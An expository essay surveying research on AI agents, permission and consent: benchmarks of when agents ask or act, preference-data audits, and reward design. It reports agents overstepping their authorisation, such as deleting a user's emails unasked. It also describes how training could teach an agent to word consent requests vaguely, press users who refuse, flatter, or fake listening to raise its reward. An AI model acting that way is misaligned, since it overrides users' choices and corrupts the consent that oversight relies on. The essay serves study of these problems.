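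An answer can also change when it should stay the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is about as often as verdicts changed when the same question was repeated. Retelling the conflict from another point of view changed 24.3%. Changing how the question was asked had an even larger effect. On a smaller sample, only 35.7% of verdicts were the same under all three ways of asking, which included requesting the explanation before the verdict and giving the model the story with no instructions.

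A developer who tests a model on one description of a consent dispute, with one form of question, learns little about what the model would conclude from the other party's account. Checking whether the model agrees with people on a standard set of cases doesn't solve this. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added details to dilemmas about breaking moral rules and compared 22 models with 132 people. The details stated the good that breaking the rule would do, described the suffering it would relieve, or made the person in need a relative. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, as people did. But a model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift in the same cases.

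The stated benefits had the largest effect on most of the models but the smallest effect on people, who responded most strongly to the relationship. This raises the worry that, when consent is at issue, a sentence about an action's benefits might influence an assistant more than its user. The study doesn't show this directly, because it compares which details had the largest effect on each group, and none of the details it added concerned consent.

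### When an agent should ask

The most detailed test of permission, *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), uses newer models and 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each scenario contains a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model must choose whether to go ahead, ask the user's permission, ask for a missing fact or decline for another reason. For example, an agent that doesn't know which of two reports to move is missing a fact, while an agent that knows everything about a report may still need permission to delete it.

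Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs, 12 for each of four features: whether the user requested the action, how much harm a mistake would cause, whether the action can be undone, and whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the proposed action is to move a meeting to 3 p.m. The user told the agent to move it in one version but only asked it to look for calendar conflicts in the other. Ten models from five families responded to every scenario five times.

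Three computer-science students who had not helped to write the scenarios labelled them independently. Their agreement was modest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was .543 on whether to act and .437 on the choice among the four responses. All three agreed on 79 scenarios, two of the three agreed on 70, and all three differed on the other seven. The models matched the majority label between 50.6% and 73.4% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a policy of always asking permission.

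To test how much one can conclude from such a score, Pochampally wrote a rule that only checks for certain words and phrases. The rule is to ask for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact, to ask permission if it instead contains one of 14 risk words outside the user's instruction, and otherwise to act. It matched the students' decisions on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. However, its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so comparing it with the models isn't fair, but its results show that a system can score well while ignoring most of the differences the pairs were designed to test.

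The models responded to many of these differences. Each model became less likely to act, as the design intended, in between 22 and 34 of the 48 pairs (45.8% to 70.8%). Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students most often but was the least responsive to these differences. Raising the stakes didn't change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs about stakes.

But a model can respond to a difference without being right about it. The students' votes moved in the intended direction in only 20 pairs, fewer than for any model. The students may have missed distinctions that matter, or the pairs may have included distinctions that people don't think should affect the decision. Three students are too few to tell which explanation is correct.

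### Permission and the words that go with it

The pairs that vary whether the user requested the action come closest to isolating permission, because the action and its context are identical in both versions. Every model was 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to take the action when the user had not requested it. This is strong evidence that the models respond to whether the user asked for something, at least when they judge a proposed action.

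The students were less strict about permission than the models. Their votes for acting fell from 80.6% to 52.8%, and in 8 of the 12 pairs the majority would still have acted without a request. Training these models to copy the students would make them less careful about permission. Whether that would be an improvement depends on what users want, and three students with a background in AI may not be typical users.

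Pochampally also checked whether alarming words drove the models' decisions. Each of six sets had four scenarios, which combined alarming or mild wording with serious or slight consequences. One set paired "permanently delete" or "remove" with a disposable cache file or a thesis. In every set, the consequences affected the average rate of acting at least as much as the wording did. For the files, changing the consequences shifted the rate by 28 points, while changing the wording shifted it by 2. For sending an email, each change shifted the rate by 1 point. These results count against the idea that all the models rely on one list of alarming words, as the keyword rule does, though each set contains only four scenarios.

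The evidence on stakes and reversibility is weaker because 13 of those 24 pairs also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. When the stakes pairs with such changes are excluded, GPT-5.6 Sol's average response falls from 41.7 points to 12.0, while Claude Opus 4.8's rises from 65 to 100. Pochampally built the 12 pairs for each feature from only three families of scenarios, so the results may reflect those scenarios more than stakes or reversibility in general.

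The form of the question also had a large effect on some models. Pochampally presented 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent formats: the original menu, the same options in a balanced order, a shorter version, a version worded like a policy, and an open question with no options. The rate at which Claude Opus 4.8 chose to act stayed within 4.2 points of its rate with the original menu, while GPT-OSS-20B's rate shifted by as much as 52.5 points. A developer could make GPT-OSS-20B look cautious or reckless by rewording the question, without changing what the user had permitted.

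### Judging an action and taking one

In these tests, the model judges a proposed action, whereas an agent carrying out a task has to choose its own action and notice that it might need permission. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks and gave the models 15 simulated tools and up to three turns, without showing them the proposed action. The models could ask the user a question at any point, but the instructions did not mention permission.

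All ten models asked the user less often than they had when judging. The table shows four of them. Its last two columns cover the 29 scenarios in which the instruction and context supplied every detail the tool needed.

| | Asked permission when judging | Asked the user when acting | Chose to act when judging | Used the proposed tool when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% | 45.5% | 81.4% |
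| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% | 61.4% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% | 64.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% | 72.4% | 64.8% |

The two Gemini models asked less and acted much more. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also asked less, but they used the proposed tool slightly less often than their judgements would suggest. An agent can sometimes avoid overstepping without asking. If the user only wants to know about conflicts in her calendar, for example, the agent can report them and stop, which requires no permission. A low rate of asking is therefore worrying mainly when the agent takes the action anyway.

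The experiment doesn't explain the drop in asking, because the tasks differed from the judgements in several ways at once. The proposed action was hidden, the model had to build its own, the reply format was different, and nothing reminded the model that permission might be an issue. The last difference is an obvious possible cause, since a menu that includes "ask for permission" reveals what is being tested, and real users rarely supply such a menu. Finding the cause would require changing these features one at a time in the same scenarios.

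When agents did ask, they mostly acted on the answer. Pochampally replied to 227 questions with the same sentence, telling the agent to go ahead. Of these, 120 were simple requests for permission, and the agent then used the tool in 117 cases. The rest offered alternatives, asked about timing or asked for both permission and information, so a plain yes often didn't answer them. In a separate study with five model families, the simulated user refused permission in 268 conversations, and no agent took the refused action. In a quarter of the task designs, the prompt left out the text of a message the agent was supposed to send, which may have made it harder for the agent to go ahead despite a refusal.

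### When the rule is written down

Models did far better when they had a written rule about when to ask. Pochampally gave three of them 96 cases in which the right decision followed from a stated policy. A calendar policy, for example, might let the agent reschedule a meeting if every attendee is an employee, unless the meeting falls in a protected time slot. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy when they should act and when they should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The three models also decided correctly at all 17 decision points taken from simulated retail tasks, where the policy required the customer's explicit confirmation before any important change to an order.

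One of the three was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that had almost stopped asking in the earlier tasks. It can follow a rule about permission when given one. This supports the view that developers should write such rules down, but only where they can list the relevant facts in advance. The policies in the test supplied every fact the model needed and stated exactly when it needed approval. An instruction such as "clean up my Downloads folder" leaves the agent to work out both. The tests also treated a typed "yes" as permission and included no cases where the user had misunderstood the question or was afraid to refuse.

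### Overstepping without doing harm

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced another benchmark, AuthorizationBench, which tests only what agents do. In its opening example, Emily asks an agent which messages in her inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already deleted several messages. They were all advertisements, so she lost nothing of value, but she hadn't authorised the deletions. An outcome signal that penalised only the loss of valuable messages or leaks of data would give this agent full marks.

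The researchers collected 44 real cases in which agents had gone beyond their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. For each task they specified the user's instruction, what would count as completing the task, and one or more actions that would exceed the instruction. They left those actions technically possible, so any restraint had to come from the agent itself. Four models attempted the tasks at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools). A language model judged the 6,864 runs, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with 97% of its verdicts on overstepping.

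Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst. It was almost the same in runs where the agent completed the task (19.1%), and it barely differed between low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high (19.1%). Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond what she authorised. That is probably too pessimistic for everyday use, because they based the tasks on known failures and included pressures that might lead an agent to overstep. But they counted only the actions they had listed for each task, so they may have missed others.

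Ninety-one pairs of tasks varied whether overstepping would cause direct harm to safety or privacy. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it would and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that was not statistically reliable overall. If the agents held back only to avoid harm, they should have overstepped much more often when there was no harm to avoid. The small difference is consistent with agents giving some weight to permission itself, but also with agents not noticing harm, or usually sticking to the task for reasons unrelated to harm or permission. Pochampally's pairs about what the user requested are better evidence because they vary the permission and keep the action the same.

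In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when hostile instructions were planted in their materials (17.6%). Tests that focus on attacks will therefore miss many of the failures users are likely to encounter.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. Asking probably prevents overstepping in some cases, because the simulated user refused any proposal that went beyond the instruction. But the researchers did not randomly assign agents to ask, so asking may not explain the whole difference. Agents may be more likely both to ask and to stay within the instruction when a task's limits are easy to see. A better test would be to instruct a random half of the agents to check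 with the user first.

### Good reasoning about a dilemma

*MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark with "procedural" in its title, scores models' written reasoning about moral dilemmas. It contains 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria for reasoning about them, written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. A language model checks which criteria another model's reasoning meets, and the weighted results add up to the score. The criteria cover whether the reasoning is clear, identifies the relevant considerations and weighs them against one another logically, and whether the resulting advice is helpful and harmless. On average, the models met about 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only about 48% of those on logic.

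The procedure being tested is the model's own thinking, not its treatment of the people affected. An individual criterion might reward a model for mentioning that a patient refused treatment, but the total combines that point with at least 19 others. The criteria were also intended to be neutral between defensible conclusions. When experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite answers to the same 30 dilemmas, the two sets of arguments scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. This neutrality is a strength for judging reasoning, but in a dilemma about whether to override a refusal, a thorough argument for overriding it could score as well as a thorough argument for respecting it. A high score also doesn't show whether the model would have stopped to ask the people affected.

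### The thinner evidence on voice

There is much less evidence about voice than about permission. DelegationBench and AuthorizationBench both concern permission from the user who gives the instructions, and neither varies whether other people affected by an action had a chance to speak. The closest test is a set of 12 DelegationBench pairs that vary whether other people will see the result, but people can see a result without having had a say in it. Visibility changed the models' rate of acting by less than 17 points, and a majority of the students would have acted in both versions of every pair.

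*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 models respond to requests that affect how much power other people have, where voice ought to matter. Users asked for help gaining power, reducing someone else's power, or taking power from someone else. The models refused 3.1% of the first kind, 14.5% of the second and 23.6% of the third. They refused to help take power from a whole society three times as often as from an individual. However, the researchers left out how the user planned to get the power, so that the method could not explain a refusal. The same request could come from a user who plans to win a vote or from one who plans to cancel it. The results therefore show that the models respond to who loses power, but not whether they respond to how it is taken.

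Research on voice mostly concerns people's reactions or systems designed to be fair. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports that people felt heard when they could express their views and see how the process used their contributions. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) defines fairness as everyone having equal influence over a decision, and builds that requirement into the learning algorithm. Neither paper shows whether a model trained on human judgements learns to value voice.

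A direct test could use three versions of the road closure, with the same vote and effects on traffic. In the first, councillors read the residents' submissions and then vote. In the second, they vote and read the submissions afterwards. In the third, they hold a well-attended meeting and throw the submissions away unread. A model that responds only to outward signs would rate the third version about as highly as the first, because both contain a consultation. Researchers would need human ratings of all three for comparison, since people also give some credit to a hearing that comes too late to change anything.

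## How procedure signals and outcome signals differ in training

The scores a model received in training partly determine whether it rates an empty consultation as highly as a real one. For the agent that looks for a care home for a woman's father, an outcome signal would score the home it finds by cost, distance from the family and inspection rating. A procedure signal would score whether the agent had the father's agreement before it sent out his medical history.

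The two scores need different evidence. For the outcome score, a program can look up cost and distance. To score the agreement, a judge needs the messages, their order, and some facts that no message contains, such as whether the father felt able to refuse the daughter he depends on. Even a judge who knows all this conveys very little of it by picking the better of two transcripts. As *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out, such comparisons leave out how strong a preference is and whether it is a personal taste or a view about the public good. A rater who wouldn't mind if an agent didn't ask him, but thinks an agent must always ask, can't express that difference by picking a transcript.

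Procedure and outcome scores can also arrive at different times. As soon as the agent sends the records, a judge can tell whether it asked first, so a procedure signal can correct that step. It may take months to find out whether the home suits the father, and by then any of several hundred steps could have caused the result. But a procedure score given when the father agrees won't reflect that he was under pressure if he says so only weeks later.

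An agent can game either signal. It can raise an outcome score by choosing a care home with a good rating and bad staff, but it doesn't control the inspectors who give the ratings. Much of the evidence for a procedure signal, by contrast, is text the agent helps produce, since it words the request, chooses when to send it and may keep the log.

Errors in the outcome signal and the procedure signal have different effects. Suppose an agent is finding a care home for someone's father. If the outcome signal rates a home too highly, he can still refuse it as long as the agent asks him. If the procedure signal counts a confused nod as agreement, he loses that chance to refuse, even if the outcome signal is accurate. A procedure signal can also be too strict. An agent penalized for every step taken without written agreement may lose the last vacancy while waiting for a signature.

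### Rewarding correct steps

Machine-learning researchers first worked in mathematics when comparing feedback on results with feedback on steps. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on primary-school word problems. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on every step, but feedback on steps, or from a reward model that imitated it, left fewer mistakes in the reasoning behind those answers. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to harder competition problems (*Let's Verify Step by Step*). A reward model trained on these labels picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers. This approach, called process supervision, is now used outside mathematics too. Some developers, for example, reward a model's reasoning about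 moral dilemmas as well as its decision.

Someone labeling a step in a proof checks whether it follows from the earlier steps. The step matters because it leads to the answer, and a different valid proof would work just as well. The father's agreement is different because no other step can replace it, even though the argument for moving him may be sound without it.

Process supervision could still teach a procedural value if the labels reflected one. A labeller could mark "send the medical history" as an error whenever nobody has asked the father, and the reward model could learn to penalise sending it without asking. But the labeller would have to supply that judgement, because no rule of inference forbids the step. Grading written reasoning also doesn't ensure that a model acts on its judgement, since it can earn credit for writing that the father ought to agree and then send the records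 anyway.

### What preference data contain

Without such labels, a concern for procedure has to come from ordinary preference data. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) looked for human values in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of paired answers published by Anthropic. Five researchers sorted 6,501 items into seven categories. About 68% went to seeking information or knowledge, and only 3.12% to justice and the rights of people and animals, which covers privacy and autonomy. A classifier trained on these labels assigned that category to 1.76% of the full dataset, and to 0.17% and 0.04% of two other datasets.

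These figures measure what the conversations were about. The classifier found the same share, 1.76%, among the answers raters chose and the answers they rejected. In one item in the category, a user asks how to buy a slave, and the topic is the same whichever answer the rater chose. The audit therefore shows that raters had few chances to reward respect for rights, but not whether they did so.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) first identified the features that differ between paired answers in seven datasets, then estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length fixed. The first step matters because if both answers in every pair ask for permission, or neither does, we can't tell from the ratings whether raters care about it.

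In HH-RLHF, answers that gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question won about 7 percentage points more often. In Community Alignment, a newer dataset, presenting an answer as dependent on the user's own preferences and circumstances changed its win rate by only 1 point. On LMArena, where members of the public vote on answers, answers that refused a request won 31 points less often. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that the two answers differed in their use of ethical considerations in 19% of arena comparisons and 48% of those in PRISM, a dataset about contested values, and that arena voters barely favored answers that included such considerations.

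Clarifying questions differ from requests for permission, and the questions raters disliked may have been unnecessary. But training on these choices rewards a model for answering when it should ask. Movva and colleagues warn that the model may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty.

Raters also depart from principles that developers might expect them to follow. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge which answer in each pair, if either, each of 21 principles favoured. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, the HH-RLHF raters chose the other answer 28.9% of the time. Some of those disagreements may be GPT-4o's mistakes.

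Buyl and colleagues also compared reward models with the language models trained on them, and the results are more troubling. They ranked the principles by how often each prevailed in a conflict. Two reward models trained on HH-RLHF ordered 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the human raters. The language models trained with those reward models differed from the raters on 71% and 44% of pairs, no better than before training (69% and 39%). The researchers asked the language models which answer they preferred but did not study the answers the models wrote, so the models' behavior may have changed more than these figures suggest. Still, a language model might not learn a concern for procedure even when its reward model has learned it from the raters.

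A reward model's scores also depend on the pretrained model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models trained on identical preference data favoured "agency" when built on Llama and "communion" when built on Gemma. Psychologists use these two broad dimensions to describe values. Developers who collect the same judgements about consultation may therefore get reward models that score it differently if they start from different pretrained models.

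### Approval from people who hand over their decisions

A person can lose control over a decision during a conversation and still be pleased with the conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?*. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. This potential exists when, for example, an assistant confirms a delusion, calls a partner "toxic", or writes every message that a user sends to her boyfriend.

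Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

To study approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline, and this held for beliefs, value judgements and actions. The comparison is limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply.

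The pattern changed when the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened. Approval fell well below the baseline when users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. Researchers often recognised these cases because users expressed regret. Approval stayed above the baseline when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Later ratings might therefore help identify a message the user regrets sending, but they would be less likely to reveal a false belief that she got from the assistant and still holds.

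Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model (which they call a preference model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 3,600 candidate conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and another model graded whether each reply supported disempowerment. For example, the grader might mark a direct verdict on a moral question as disempowering, but not a reply that asked for the user's consent or referred her back to her own values.

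The researchers had the preference model choose the best reply from larger and larger groups of candidates, which imitates stronger and stronger training. The share of disempowering replies among those chosen hardly changed as the groups grew, though it would have fallen if the model had discouraged such replies. The prompts were artificial, and the grader was unreliable. It sometimes graded identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best", so it too could mistake an outward sign of respect for actual respect.

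Sharma and colleagues offer two readings of their results. Short-term approval may be a poor guide to what people want in the longer run, in which case developers should collect ratings later. Or people may robustly want to defer to the assistant, in which case an assistant that insists on handing every decision back is overriding its user's choice. Researchers can't tell from the thumbs data which reading is right. They could randomly assign users to get either a verdict or help in thinking the question through, and ask them a month later which they would want next time. Until someone does this, an assistant could ask the user which kind of help she wants, which would respect her under either reading.

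### When a means becomes an end

Suppose developers do manage to give consultation a positive score. The system may still go wrong if the score treats consultation as valuable for the wrong reason. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, proved how large the damage can be, using an example with three states. A planning office can illustrate them:

- Routine work, with a reward of 0. The office tries to get a project ready, and each month has a 1% chance of succeeding.
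- A public hearing, with a reward of −1, because it takes up everyone's evening. Afterwards the office can complete the scheme or hold another hearing.
- A completed road scheme, with a reward of 100. The office then returns to routine work.

An office that completes every scheme earns 99 points per cycle. A cycle takes 102 months on average, so the office earns about 0.97 points a month, the most any policy can earn. An office that reaches the hearing stage and stays there earns −1 point a month, which is the lowest possible rate.

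Now suppose the learned reward for a hearing is 5 instead of −1. The full cycle then earns 105 points in 102 months, or about 1.03 a month, while endless hearings earn 5 a month. A system that maximises the learned reward will hold hearings for ever and never improve a road. Any score above about 0.99 for a hearing has the same effect, so an error of about 2 points is enough, even though a scheme earns 100.

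The general theorem concerns a learned reward that mixes what a state is worth in itself with what it leads to. Apart from a change of scale and an added constant,

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where "value" measures the rewards that will follow under the best policy, relative to its average, and β is the degree of confusion. However small β is, if it stays above some fixed positive number, the policy that maximises the learned reward is the worst possible one once the final reward is large enough and the chance of leaving routine work is small enough.

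Ordinary reward learning can produce this confusion. The standard method assumes that raters add up the rewards in the clips they see. But a rater may prefer a clip that ends in a hearing because she expects a good road to follow. Marklund and colleagues proved that the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant if raters count expected future rewards this way, and the comparisons show single steps and connect all the states. In the planning office, this learned reward leads to endless hearings whenever a scheme is worth more than about 1.01 points. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value, which can still fail.

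The proofs of disaster cover only this small example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the valuable result is rare and the step before it is easy to repeat. Hearings are one such easily repeated step.

Their example also assumes that the hearing has no value of its own. Many residents value having a say in a decision, apart from any effect on the road, but a fifth hearing about a road that nobody will ever change gives them little. Developers could therefore award the 5 points only when the office completes a scheme after considering what residents said. The full cycle would then earn 104 points, or 1.02 a month, and endless hearings would again earn −1. To apply this score, the system needs a record of the hearing, the same fix that the council's two-week decision needed.

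The opposite mistake is to treat consultation only as a means to better outcomes. Suppose a hearing reduces a system's reward by 1 point and prevents an error that would reduce it by 10. If the system would otherwise make the error 20% of the time, a hearing prevents an average loss of 2 points, so the system consults. If better predictions lower the error rate to 5%, a hearing prevents an average loss of only half a point, so the system stops consulting, even though its reward function hasn't changed. Until then, it may have behaved exactly like a system that valued residents' voice. Giving consultation its own weight in the reward function helps, but the system will still skip a hearing when it would gain more than that weight by doing so.

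### Optimising for a recorded "yes"

With consent, the system can also influence the answer that earns the reward. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for each task it completes with a recorded "yes", 0 if the user refuses, and −10 for acting without asking. If it asks, "May I send your father's medical history to five care homes?", 60% of users agree. If it asks, "Shall I take care of the enquiries?", 90% agree. The vague question earns 0.9 points on average and the clear one 0.6, and the log records agreement to either as "yes". The agent can also raise its reward by pressing users who refuse. If 30% of those who refuse the clear question give in when asked again, its average rises from 0.6 to 0.72.

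This is Kumar's problem again, and it can arise without any plan to manipulate people, because training reinforces whichever wording scores well.

Developers could score a refusal the same as an agreement, as long as the agent respects it. This would remove the agent's incentive to push for a "yes", but also its incentive to be useful, so it might propose things that everyone turns down. A better approach might be to have a judge score the agent's request without seeing the user's reply, and to ask a sample of users later whether they had meant to allow what the agent did.

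This argument is based on incentives rather than on observing a model that learned to extract consent. Experiments have found, however, that being asked questions changes how carefully people check what follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as renting a flat or buying a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. It gave each person one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement.

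People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss an error on a subject they had been asked about. For example, someone who says she wants a professional to fit the lock might accept an installer who can't come before her deadline. The effect may be partly due to the recommendations, which followed people's answers. The questions were also about preferences, not permission. Even so, a developer who treats acceptance as a sign of good consultation would reward an assistant for making people less careful about checking its recommendations.

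Training can also teach a model to appear to listen. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that penalised a counselling model for, among other habits, repeating what the person had just said to show understanding before asking the next question. This repetition made replies longer without adding clinical value. A reward for voice could encourage the same habit in a planning system, which might quote every objection in its report without changing the plan.

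### Moral reasoning and written principles

One possible remedy is to reward a model for reasoning from moral rules. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) trained a small language model, Qwen-3-4B, with rewards for both its decision and its reasoning. The study used 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, and had Claude Sonnet 4 work out what utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics would each recommend. On dilemmas the model hadn't seen, its agreement with utilitarianism rose by 0.757 and with deontology by 0.450, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures agreement with one theory relative to the others.

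The gains suggest that a model can apply a style of moral decision-making to new cases, but they are weaker evidence that it learned the rules themselves. In the evaluation set, the first of the two actions was the deontological choice 74.7% of the time, so a model could match many of the labels by favouring the first action. The model also has only two actions to choose from, so it can't ask the people involved unless that is one of the two.

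Correcting the preference data is more direct. Movva and colleagues found arena comparisons in which voters had preferred a harmful answer to a refusal, and reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of them. Training a reward model on the corrected data raised its score on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss on other tests. Guessing would score 25% on the safety test. Developers could also reverse the labels on pairs in which an answer won by acting without permission.

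Developers can also build the reward from written principles. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, into 329 separately scored items. They combined 89 of these in a weighted sum and estimated the initial weights from language models' rankings of answers. The initial weights rewarded sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user's stated opinion. Because the researchers could inspect the weights, they were able to find this reward and turn it into a penalty. The models they then trained were much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics left out of the training.

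Gaebler and colleagues scored sycophancy by comparing each answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, so the reward is based on a matched pair of prompts. Respect for consent could be scored the same way, by deleting the user's permission from the prompt and checking whether the agent still acts. But the total reward would still be a weighted sum, so a high enough helpfulness score could outweigh the penalty for acting without permission. When the researchers increased the reward for fulfilling requests, the models became more helpful and more harmful.

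The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 treats consent in everyday matters mostly as something to weigh, but sets a fixed rule against the worst abuses of process. Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and consent is one of several factors to weigh when a request could cause harm. To judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is widely recognised as fair, whether the power remains accountable, and whether the attempt is open or relies on secrecy. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control is one of a few things the document rules out absolutely.

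The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is more specific about agents. An agent should work within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, which covers the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the decisions it must bring back for approval. The care-home agent would have to agree with the daughter on what it may do, but that agreement wouldn't by itself give her father a say.

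A principle in either document can shape a model's conduct only if training includes situations where it makes a difference. Gaebler and colleagues left out 240 of their 329 items, mostly because the behaviour those items described rarely or never varied in the collected answers. An item about asking permission would be left out for the same reason if no situation in the training set required permission.
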